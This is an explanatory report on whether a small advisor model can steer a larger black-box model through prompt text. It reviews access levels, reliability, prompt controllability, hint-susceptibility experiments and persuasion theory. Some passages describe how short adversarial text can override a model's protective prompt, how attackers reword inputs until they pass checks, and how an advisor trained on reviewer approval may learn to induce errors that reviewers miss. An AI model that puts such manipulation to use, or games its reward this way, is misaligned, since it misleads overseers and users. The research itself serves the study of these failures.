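# Whether a small model can reliably steer a much larger model without access to its weights

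## What it means to steer a model from outside

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Whoever holds the weights can change that behaviour by training the model further. Everyone else can change only the text that goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out. Steering a model from outside means controlling its input, or how its output is used, to get behaviour chosen in advance without changing the weights. Whether a small model can reliably do this to a much larger one depends partly on what "reliably" means.

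An accounting firm might check tax returns with a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. The firm uses it through an API, which sends text to the vendor's servers and returns the model's reply. The model reasons well in general but makes mistakes on the firm's kind of return, and the firm cannot retrain it. The firm can, however, download an open model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, and train it on past returns to write a short note about each new one. The note goes into the prompt beside the return, and the frontier model writes the answer. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built almost this arrangement in *How to Train Your Advisor*, with small open models writing notes for GPT and Gemini models. This report calls the small model the advisor and the large one the receiver, following Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment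 via Bayesian Persuasion*. "Receiver" comes from the theory of persuasion, where the other party is called the sender.

"Cannot retrain" is close to literal for some vendors. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let customers submit training examples and get back an adjusted copy of certain models. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed the self-serve version to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 it will accept no new jobs from anyone. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) objected in *BBox-Adapter* that fine-tuning customers could not see which parts of the model the vendor was training, had to upload private data, and paid far more than for ordinary queries. A firm that picks an open-weight receiver avoids these problems but has to run a very large model itself.

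### Levels of access

Security testers have terms for how much of a system an outsider can see, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies them to AI models. With black-box access, a user designs inputs and reads the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one). White-box access gives the user full access to the weights, internal activations and gradients, and the freedom to retrain the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use the same scale for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). For steering, Sun and colleagues make a more useful distinction, classifying methods by whether they need the weights and whether they need the token probabilities.

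| What the outsider has | What steering it permits |
|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Putting notes in the prompt; rewriting, choosing among or blocking answers |
| Text with token probabilities (a form of grey-box) | All of that, and mixing a small model's probabilities into the large model's while it writes |
| Weights (white-box) | All of that, and retraining the model or altering its internal activations |

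Strictly, black-box access to a model means access to its text and nothing else, but researchers sometimes use the term more loosely. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes its method, proxy-tuning, as working on black-box models. The method takes the difference between a small model's token scores after and before tuning and adds it to the large model's scores, so it needs access to the large model's scores and a vocabulary that both models share.

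Buyers of the newest models should probably also plan to receive only text. Anthropic offers a layer that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the token-probability settings among those the layer ignores. OpenAI's case is less clear. In a forum thread called *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer describes switching off the models' reasoning to get token probabilities at all. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, and that model rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If the developer's account still applies, GPT-6.2 Astra provides no token probabilities, but the account is a customer's report about older models, not a statement of OpenAI's policy.

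Vendors have a motive to withhold the numbers, because outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues point out. OpenAI also withholds the text of the reasoning. An advisor attached to a receiver with hidden reasoning gets only the answer, so it cannot identify the step at which a calculation went wrong.

### Advice, correction and blocking

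A small model that works only through text can act in three ways. It can give the receiver advice to read before answering, rewrite or choose among finished answers, or block the exchange. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, the token-by-token production of an answer. Methods that act during decoding often need token scores or internal states, so they mostly can't be used with a black-box receiver.

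In practice, the channels differ in who writes the final text. Under advice, the receiver writes it, so the answer draws on the larger model's full ability, but the receiver may also misread or ignore the note. If the receiver drafts an answer, the advisor comments and the receiver revises, that is still advice because the receiver writes the final version.

A corrector does not depend on the receiver following its guidance. Aligner, for example, is a separate model that learns to turn a first answer into a more helpful and less harmful one. But this means the weaker model writes the final version of a text that may be beyond its ability. Selection avoids this problem because every candidate comes from the larger model. Sun and colleagues train an adapter with only 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters, which only scores sentences that the larger model proposes. However, a selector can only choose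 from what the receiver produces.

Blocking is the most limited way to steer a model. A filter can refuse a request before it reaches the model or withhold the answer afterwards, but it can't improve the answer. Filters also block some harmless requests. Pan and colleagues tested RA-LLM, a method that drops random parts of a request and runs a safety check, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The share of adversarial attacks that failed rose from 37.6% to 98.0%, but the share of harmless questions that went unanswered also rose, from about 5% to 36%. Llama 2 7B is old and small, so these figures don't show how a filter would affect a frontier system, but anyone who sets a blocker's threshold has to weigh stopping more attacks against refusing more harmless requests.

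### Steering is not supervising

Weak-to-strong generalisation is easy to confuse with steering because it also uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it requires access to the stronger model's weights. The small model labels examples, and somebody trains the large model on those labels in the hope that it learns the intended task but not the labeller's mistakes. Bai and colleagues describe the risk as a trade-off in which the strong model may use its own reasoning to do better than its teacher, or may simply imitate the teacher and get worse.

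Steering from outside does not change the large model's weights. A wrong note spoils only one answer, whereas a wrong label used in training can alter the weights and affect answers to later questions. But an advisor has to write a note for every query, and the large model has to use each one well, while a supervisor's work ends when training does. Evidence about training does not necessarily apply to steering. If a large model outperforms the weaker model that supervised its training, that does not show how it would respond to a paragraph of advice in its prompt.

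### Four meanings of "reliably"

The receiver, working alone, gives the wanted answer to input *x* with probability *a(x)*. With the small model attached, that probability becomes *b(x)*. The weakest claim people make when they call steering "reliable" is that *b* is higher than *a* on average over some set of test questions. Benchmark scores measure this.

A stronger claim is that advice never makes the result worse, so *b(x)* ≥ *a(x)* for every input. A method can satisfy the claim about averages and still fail this one badly. Suppose the accounting firm tests its advisor on 1,000 returns, with these (invented) results.

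| Returns | Number | Right without advice | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 630 (70%) | 720 (80%) |
| With foreign income | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 710 (71%) | 770 (77%) |

With the advisor, accuracy rises by six points overall but drops by thirty on tax returns with foreign income, which a summary reporting only the overall figure would miss. Perhaps the advisor trained mostly on ordinary returns and learned to recommend a deduction that does not apply to income from abroad. It may also have introduced errors on ordinary returns, because a net gain of 90 correct answers could consist of 120 wrong answers corrected and 30 right answers made wrong.

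If a mistake on an ordinary return costs the firm $100 and a mistake on foreign income costs $2,000, the errors cost $67,000 without advice and $118,000 with it, even though the advice makes the system more accurate overall.

No benchmark can establish "never worse", because the claim covers every input and a benchmark contains only a few hundred. If the firm checked 300 random returns and found no spoiled answers, the true rate of spoiling could still be as high as about 1%, since the usual 95% upper bound is three divided by the number of cases. That bound applies only to returns like those in the sample.

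"Reliable" can also mean that the gain persists when the large model is replaced. A method is model-agnostic if its owner can use the same small model with other large models without retraining it. Bai and colleagues claim this for their advisor, and Sun and colleagues for their adapter. This matters to the firm because vendors retire models. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and guarantees only six months' notice for its generally available models. An advisor that works only with that version will be usable for about sixteen months at most. OpenAI's recommended replacement is a later-generation model that has different gaps in its knowledge and may respond differently to advice.

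The most demanding meaning is safety against an adversary. It requires a worst-case guarantee, a bound on failure that holds for every input, including those an attacker picks after studying the system: 1 − *b(x)* ≤ ε for all *x*, with ε small. This condition neither implies "never worse" nor follows from it. If the receiver alone fails on every return of some obscure type, an advisor that changes nothing there is never worse but offers no protection. An advisor that raises the failure rate on some input from 1% to 3% makes the receiver worse there but can still stay within a guarantee of 5%.

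### The argument in five premises

The case for the firm's scheme, spelled out, needs five premises.

1. Text can move the receiver to the wanted behaviour.
2. The small model has something that the receiver lacks.
3. The small model's objective is the one that its owner wants.
4. The receiver heeds good advice and does not heed bad advice.
5. All of this holds on the inputs that matter most.

The premise about text is needed because the weights stay fixed, so a note can only bring out what the receiver can already do when given the right words. If no prompt gets the receiver to treat foreign income correctly, a better advisor will not help.

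A small model can have something to add even when the receiver is many times larger and has almost certainly read more tax law. It may have private information, such as the firm's past returns and its clients' preferences. If it has written thousands of notes and received a score for each resulting answer, it may also have learned which hints work on this receiver, without being much good at tax. Either advantage can shrink as receivers improve, so a gain on one receiver is weak evidence of a gain on its successor.

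The objective matters because training rewards whatever the owner measures. If the firm scores an answer by whether a reviewer approves it, the advisor learns to write notes that lead to answers reviewers will approve. Most of these answers are correct, but some will contain errors that reviewers tend to miss, and the better the advisor gets at winning approval, the more often its notes will lead to such errors.

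Heeding advice can repair the receiver's answers or spoil them. Suppose good notes reach 150 returns that the receiver would have got wrong, and bad notes reach 100 that it would have got right. If it follows 80% of the good notes and 60% of the bad, it repairs 120 answers and spoils 60, which is the net gain of 60 in the table. If it followed only 30% of the bad notes, the gain from the same advisor would be 90. Vigilance, the receiver's ability to use good advice and reject bad, therefore deserves as much attention as the quality of the notes. Correctors, selectors and filters do not depend on vigilance, but they require the small model to recognise when a larger model's answer is wrong.

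If the first four premises hold on most inputs, average performance can improve. But they can all hold for ordinary returns and fail for those with foreign income, and the stronger meanings of "reliably" depend on such cases. The advisor has had little practice on rare cases because the training data contains few of them, and they may well be the ones where mistakes are expensive. Adversarial inputs are harder still because someone is searching for inputs that make the system fail. A client who wants a false deduction approved can reword the same return a hundred times and keep the version that gets through, and the firm's 77% figure doesn't cover returns reworded in this way.

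## How far a message can move a model whose weights are fixed

The firm's scheme can work only if some note would get the receiver to treat a return correctly. Theorists have studied what any possible text could make a fixed model do, and experimenters have measured how far one ordinary sentence moves it. The firm needs both results, because a note can't help if a small model would never write it.

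### A model as a mixture of behaviours

A model trained on much of the internet can continue many kinds of text, courteous or abusive, careful or sloppy. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formula. They write the model's distribution over text, *P*, as a blend of two components:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P*₋ behaves badly in some chosen respect and *P*₊ behaves well. The weight α is the share of *P*₋ before any prompt, and safety training is meant to make it small. A prompt changes the shares according to Bayes' rule. Text that *P*₋ was more likely to produce than *P*₊ raises the share of *P*₋ in the model's next output.

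Their main theorem needs two further assumptions. Every sentence has a true score between −1 and +1 for the behaviour in question, and the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two components must also stay distinguishable: in text drawn from *P*₋, each new sentence has to be more probable under *P*₋ than under *P*₊, by an average margin of more than β in log-probability. Each such sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly *e*^β. It follows that some prompt of

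(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero.

Making a behaviour rarer gives little protection, because α enters the formula only through its logarithm. For models of the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues put log 1/α between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 10, the bad component starts with a share of about two in a billion, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives a prompt length of 2.4 sentences. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add 0.7 of a sentence. Using a perfect scorer to pick the best-behaved of 100 answers would add about half a sentence.

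Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract the model's real bad component, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length the formula implied.

The reweighting works equally well for a good component, although Wolf and colleagues prove their theorem only for bad ones. If a small share of the receiver's output distribution is text that a specialist in foreign income would write, a short note in that style could increase that share. But if the share is zero, no prompt will help, however long. The note also has to be text that the specialist component would plausibly produce, which an advisor with 7 billion weights and no such specialism may find hard to write.

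Anyone else who writes into the same prompt has the same power. Wolf and colleagues also prove that enough text can overcome a protective text at the start of the prompt, and that the amount needed grows in proportion to the protective text's length. In their experiment, the default protective prompt held the model back for about one more sentence. The firm's prompt contains documents that its clients wrote, so a client can work against the advisor's note by supplying more text.

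It is less clear how well this theory fits the firm's problem. The experiments concerned agreeableness and hostility to immigration, attitudes that show in nearly every sentence. Whether a tax deduction is correct may show in only one line of a long answer. The theorem also covers only the next sentence the model writes. A "component that gets tax right" may not exist as a separate, recognisable style.

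### Which outputs some prompt can produce

Control engineers study which states a machine can reach from its current state, and *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same question to language models. The reachable set of a starting text is the set of outputs that the model will produce for some added control text. The paper calls a model *k*-ε controllable on a dataset of starting texts and target outputs if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some control text of *k* tokens or fewer produces the target.

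"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens that, when placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. When the target was the token that really came next, the search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases for each of Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. When the target was one of the model's 75 most likely tokens, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the most likely to the least likely, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon 7B, though some of the least likely tokens became the top choice after four added tokens or fewer.

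These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues prove an upper limit for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output from the fixed text may have a component that points away from the target. If that component is larger than a constant times *k*, no control text of *k* tokens can cancel it. Longer messages can therefore move the output further, at least within one layer.

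The 97% result is weaker evidence about the firm's advisor than it appears. The experiments targeted one token, whereas a tax answer has hundreds. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search also used the model's gradients, which an API customer does not have. The advisor has to learn to control another language model, and Bhargava and colleagues list how well models can do this as an open problem.

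A later, broader result needs even more access. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for nearly every setting of the weights, a transformer of the common design can produce any output, given the right input. Each block adds a computed result to its own input. A normalising step keeps that result bounded, so there is always some input for which the sum equals the desired output. They had GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which it could not have seen in training.

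But the "input" here can be any list of numbers fed directly into the network. A customer can send only tokens, which correspond to a limited set of such lists. The model also writes its answer one token at a time. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems do not directly apply in that setting, and that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it.

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use ordinary prompts and distinguish three properties. An output is reachable if some prompt leads to it from a particular starting text. A model is controllable if the same outputs are reachable from nearly every starting text, and calibrated if its output matches the user's request. They asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt told the model which level it had produced. With no examples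 in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma3 4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3 3B was not. The models often overshot the requested level, even though the feedback included both that level and the actual one.

Their procedure needs only text, so the firm could use it. To test whether its advisor's notes can ever produce the right treatment of one difficult return, the firm would sample notes, run each through the receiver, and record each answer as right or wrong. Under Cheng and colleagues' formula, 72 samples are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every outcome that occurs at least 5% of the time. If all 72 answers were wrong, the firm could conclude that notes of this kind rarely work on this return, though a different kind might.

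### The measured size of the push

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a receiver moves when someone tells it an answer. The test used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Each question came with an added sentence that said a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought a particular option was the answer, and asked what the model thought. The receivers were three small open reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B.

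Guo and colleagues used a separate set of 800 pairs for each model, each pairing a question with a target option. They chose the targets, correct or not, so that the model's probability of choosing the target without a hint ranged evenly from 0 to 1. They ran each pair 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of the three hints (200 times per condition for SmolLM3), letting the model reason before it answered. Qwen and Gemma each gave 1.6 million answers. The probabilities were estimated by counting final answers, so the method doesn't need token probabilities.

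The natural scale for the result is log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. A log-odds shift is the change in this number when a message joins the prompt. Guo and colleagues found that a hint acts as an exponential tilt. If *p(j)* is the probability of option *j* without a hint, then with a hint towards option *i* the probabilities are proportional to

*p(i)* · *e*^Δ for the hinted option, and *p(j)* for every other option,

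with Δ = *S* + η. The strength *S* depends only on the source, and the susceptibility η depends only on the question and the suggested option. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. An answer with a starting probability of 0.20 then rises to about 0.65, and one at 0.90 rises to about 0.985. The other options shrink but keep their proportions, so if B was five times as likely as D before a hint towards A, it still is afterwards.

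Averaged over all 800 pairs, the dog moved Qwen by 2.40 and Gemma by 2.08. The professor moved them by 3.86 and 3.42. The friend had almost the same effect as the dog. In some of their written reasoning, the models invented reasons for being swayed, as when Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

The formula fits well. A tilt fitted separately to each pair and source removed 95% to 99% of the gap between the distributions with and without a hint, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The simpler version, with one strength per source and one susceptibility per pair, removed 93% to 98%. It also predicted responses that were not used to fit it. When Guo and colleagues held out a pair's answers under one source and estimated the pair's susceptibility from the other two sources, the prediction error was between a quarter and a third of the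 error from using the source's average alone.

Susceptibility depends largely on the question. Shifts under the dog and friend hints correlated at 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. Susceptibility also varies widely between questions. Qwen's shifts under the dog hint had a standard deviation of about 1.2, partly due to counting noise. For an answer that starts at 0.50, a shift one standard deviation below the mean gives about 0.77, and one above gives about 0.97. An advisor or attacker that had learned which questions are susceptible could predict where its notes would have the most effect.

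The average shift was roughly constant only for starting probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Outside that range, the counts are weak evidence of the shift. If an option never comes up in 500 runs without a hint or in 500 with one, the estimated shift is zero, even if the hint made a very rare answer ten times as common. The firm therefore learns little about the returns where an advisor would be most valuable, which are those the receiver almost never gets right alone.

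### Hints from sources declared unreliable

A message that strongly shifts a model's answer is useful if the size of the shift matches the source's reliability. Guo and colleagues tested this on Qwen and Gemma with 200 pairs each. The prompt gave a prediction from an independent predictor, described as being right with probability *r* and otherwise picking evenly among the three wrong options. They varied only the declared accuracy and kept the predictions the same. Stating in advance how the message is generated is close to what persuasion theory calls commitment.

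Bayes' rule determines how the receiver should respond. If option X is right, the predictor names it with probability *r*; if X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The message "X" should therefore multiply the receiver's odds on X by 3*r*/(1 − *r*), whatever those odds were before. It should leave the odds unchanged when *r* is 25%, which is chance, and lower them when *r* is below that.

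| Declared accuracy | Shift by Bayes' rule | Mean shift, Qwen | Mean shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.4 | +2.1 |

If a predictor is always wrong, the option it names must be wrong. Yet when such a predictor named an option, Qwen's average rate of choosing it rose from 49% to 79%, and Gemma's from 49% to 73%. As a predictor's declared accuracy goes from 5% to 95%, the shift in log-odds toward the option it names should rise by 5.9, but it rose by 1.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma. Qwen's shift happens to be about right for a source that is 95% accurate, while Gemma's is less than half as large as it should be.

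These models can move away from an option that the prompt mentions, as well as towards it. When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the shifts were −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma. But the models fail to work out from a stated accuracy that they should discount or reverse the advice.

Plainer warnings helped more. When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the average shift fell to +0.44 in both models. That average includes large shifts in both directions, and in some of their written reasoning the models treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction to follow. Guo and colleagues also put the professor and dog hints inside a mock web page, roughly as an advisor's note might arrive, and told the model not to rely on the page's suggested answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1 to 2, but shifts of 1 to 2.1 remained.

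The effect of such indiscriminate trust depends on how good the advice is. Suppose a receiver picks the right one of four options 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time, and every hint shifts its target by 2. A correct hint raises the receiver's accuracy to 95%, and a wrong one lowers it to 43%. Hints raise average accuracy if the advisor is right more than about 53% of the time, so an advisor less accurate than the receiver can still help. With a shift of 3.86, Qwen's average for the professor, the threshold rises to about 66%. With a shift of 2, an advisor at chance would lower the receiver's accuracy to 56%, and telling these two models that the advisor was at chance would do little to prevent this.

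### Why a hint might pull regardless of its source

Guo and colleagues suggest that reward training could produce the tilt. Developers often train a model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If following a hint earns a fixed reward, an exponential tilt maximises this objective. It raises the hinted answer's log-odds by the reward divided by the weight of the penalty, whatever the question.

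That tilt compares the model's behavior on the same hinted prompt before and after training, whereas the experiments compared hinted and unhinted prompts after training. Guo and colleagues connect the two with an identity, Δ = *A* + *B* − *C*. Δ is the effect of the hint after training, *A* is its effect before training, *B* is what training adds on the hinted prompt, and *C* is how far training moves the same answer without the hint.

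The experiment used a very small transformer, 800 artificial questions and two sources, one uninformative and one right about 47.5% of the time. Before the reward training, a hint from the uninformative source had almost no effect. After 5,000 updates that rewarded following either source equally, it had a substantial effect, though the better source still had a stronger one. Across questions, the model's susceptibility to one source correlated with its susceptibility to the other at about 0.8. Much of this correlation came from the unintended drift *C*, and adding *C* back reduced it to 0.32.

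The experiment shows that reward training can produce the pattern, but it is weak evidence that reward training produced it in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues had no intermediate versions of those models, so they could not measure *A*, *B* and *C* in them. They also chose to stop at 5,000 updates because the curves at that point resembled those of the language models, so the resemblance adds little evidence.

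### From small receivers to frontier ones

Guo and colleagues used models of 2 to 3 billion parameters because generating hundreds of long answers per question would have taken too much compute on large ones. They leave open whether very large models follow the same formula. In the firm's scheme, a model of 2 to 3 billion parameters would be the advisor, not the receiver.

The limited evidence on size suggests that larger models can be steered across a wider range, but not much more accurately. In the formality task, Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger ones could reach more of the scale. But the match between the requested and actual levels improved little beyond about 4 billion parameters. The 14-billion model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels picked at random. These results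 may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger, or for tasks that don't involve style. Results in the same study also depended heavily on the task. Gemma3 4B was poor at formality but almost perfectly calibrated on the length of a string.

If reward training causes the pull, its strength should depend more on what a developer rewarded than on the number of weights, and a frontier developer could have trained its model to be sceptical of unsupported claims. Stronger receivers are also more often sure of their answers, so many of their starting probabilities fall outside the range where the shift was constant. The hints in this study gave no reasons, whereas an advisor's note can give reasons that a capable receiver can check. Good notes might therefore pull harder than a professor's unsupported word, and bad notes less. More direct evidence comes from studies that gave wrong hints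 to frontier models and malicious advice to agents.

The firm could measure its own receiver's response, since the method needs only text. Running each of 50 past returns 200 times with a note and 200 times without would take 20,000 queries. Including some deliberately wrong notes would show whether they change the receiver's answers less than correct notes do.

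## What persuasion theory promises the receiver of advice

The receivers that Guo and colleagues tested moved towards a suggested answer almost regardless of how reliable its source was. Economists usually assume a more careful receiver, which knows how the advisor chooses its messages, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action by its own standards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far an advisor with its own agenda can move such a receiver. Even a perfectly rational receiver, as careful as the firm would like its frontier model to be, can end up no better off for having read the advice.

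### The parts of the model

In the model, the receiver does not know the state of the world, ω, such as whether a deduction on a tax return is allowable. The receiver and the advisor start with the same prior μ₀, a probability for each possible state. The receiver then takes an action *a*, which gives the receiver utility *u(a, ω)* and the advisor utility *v(a, ω)*. For the firm, *u* could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while *v* is whatever reward was used to train the advisor.

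A signalling strategy π gives the probability π(*s*|ω) that the advisor sends message *s* in state ω. A receiver that knows π and reads *s* forms the posterior

μ(ω|*s*) = π(*s*|ω)μ₀(ω) / Σ π(*s*|ω′)μ₀(ω′),

where the sum runs over all states ω′. The order of play matters, and Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, spells it out. The advisor picks π, the receiver learns which π it is, and only then does chance settle the state and the message. This is what commitment means here: the advisor can't switch to a more convenient message after seeing the state.

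Messages could be anything, but the problem has a simple form. Suppose several messages all lead the receiver to the same action. The advisor can replace them with one message that recommends the action, and the receiver will still want to take it. It is therefore enough to study strategies that recommend actions and satisfy the obedience constraint. For every recommended action *a* and every alternative *a*′,

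Σ μ₀(ω) π(*a*|ω) [*u(a, ω)* − *u(a′, ω)*] ≥ 0.

### A prosecutor and a judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate their model with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge gets utility 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction and 0 for any acquittal. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (which tests to run, which witnesses to call) and must by law report its full outcome.

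With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A fully revealing investigation convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that sometimes points to the innocent. For the recommendation "convict", the obedience constraint becomes

0.3 π(convict|guilty) ≥ 0.7 π(convict|innocent).

The prosecutor loosens the constraint as far as possible by recommending conviction for every guilty defendant, and can then also recommend it for up to 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor recommends convicting all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. After a report of "guilty", the judge's posterior probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, so she is indifferent, and by assumption she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are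 innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

No other investigation gives the prosecutor a higher expected payoff. Let *v̂*(μ) be the prosecutor's payoff when the judge's probability of guilt is μ. It is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors to average out to her prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint. The prosecutor can therefore achieve any expected payoff on a straight line between two points on the graph of *v̂*. The best expected payoff at each prior is given by the concave closure *V*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below *v̂*. Here *V*(μ) = 2μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so *V*(0.3) = 0.6. The prosecutor achieves this when the judge's posterior is 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%, which average to 0.3.

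The same method works for any advisor. An advisor does best by revealing nothing if its payoff curve is concave and everything if the curve is convex.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The table counts verdicts per 100 defendants. The investigation that is best for the prosecutor gives the judge a lot of information, because it lets her identify 40 innocent people with certainty. But her verdicts are right exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

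### A guarantee that allows no help at all

Advice can't make a Bayesian receiver worse off on average if the receiver knows the adviser's strategy. The judge could always ignore the report and acquit, which would make her right 70% of the time. She convicts only when a report makes conviction at least as good as acquittal, so her expected utility across all possible reports can't fall below what she would get without them. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms receivers, limited rationality may be the cause.

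The guarantee covers only the receiver's average result, measured by its own utility, so it is weaker than the condition that advice never makes any answer worse. The prosecutor's report corrects the verdicts on 30 guilty defendants but makes the verdicts on 30 innocent ones wrong. In the firm's case, a model that checks deductions could interpret its notes with perfect rationality, yet allow twice as many deductions as it should and be right no more often than it was without the notes.

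A stricter judge would get more information from the same prosecutor. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% probable, the prosecutor's best report names all the guilty but only one innocent person in 21. She then convicts a third of defendants, and almost 97% of her verdicts are correct. If she set that standard because she thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she again gains nothing by her own measure, because 3.3 wrongful convictions per 100 defendants are as bad to her as the 30 wrongful acquittals they replace. But a judge who minds both errors equally and can commit to the 90% standard in advance raises her share of correct verdicts by 27 percentage points. In the extreme case, Kamenica and Gentzkow note, the receiver commits to the advisor's least favourite action whenever any doubt remains, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.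 The firm could try this by instructing its receiver to disallow any deduction that the note leaves in doubt. The instruction draws out more information only if the advisor is then trained with a receiver that follows it.

Sometimes an advisor with a different aim still reveals everything. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a politician wants to set a policy equal to ω, a number between 0 and 1, and a lobbyist wants it at αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed value above 1. Both suffer a loss that grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. If α is above one half, the lobbyist does best by paying for a fully revealing study, and if it is below one half, by paying for none. The lobbyist's choice depends on how strongly its ideal policy changes with ω, not on the value of ω\*. An advisor that always wants a slightly larger deduction than the law allows may therefore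 be fully informative, while one that wants the deduction allowed whatever the facts may not be. Closer interests don't always mean more information, because an advisor whose interests are closer may need to reveal less to get its way.

Competition between advisors can also force disclosure. Kamenica describes a result for several advisors who choose their investigations at the same time, with no limit on what each can investigate. In equilibrium, the receiver can only end up with beliefs at which no advisor would gain by revealing more. If the courtroom also has a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, only certainty of guilt and certainty of innocence meet this condition, so the judge learns whether the defendant is guilty. The firm could in principle train a second advisor to oppose deductions, but two small models with the same gaps in their knowledge could not reveal what neither can find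 out.

### Advice without commitment

If the prosecutor did not have to report honestly, he would call every defendant guilty. A judge who still trusted the announced investigation would convict all 100 and be right in 30 cases. A rational judge would expect this, ignore his reports and acquit everyone. She would be right 70% of the time, as she was when he could commit to honest reports, but he would lose the 60 convictions that commitment gave him.

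Economists call messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses cheap talk about a state that can take a range of values, and finds that the advisor in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the state lies in. In its best-known example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an answer equal to the state, the advisor wants one higher by a bias *b*, and each one's loss is the square of the answer's distance from the one they want. For the firm, the state could be the deductible share of an expense.

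With a bias *b* of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The receiver answers the first with 0.15 and the second with 0.65. An advisor who sees a state of exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both answers. It prefers the low answer when the state is below 0.3 and the high one when the state is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie. An equilibrium with three messages is impossible because the advisor would use the third to exaggerate. In general, an equilibrium with *N* messages can exist only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

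| Advisor's bias | Most messages that can survive | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |

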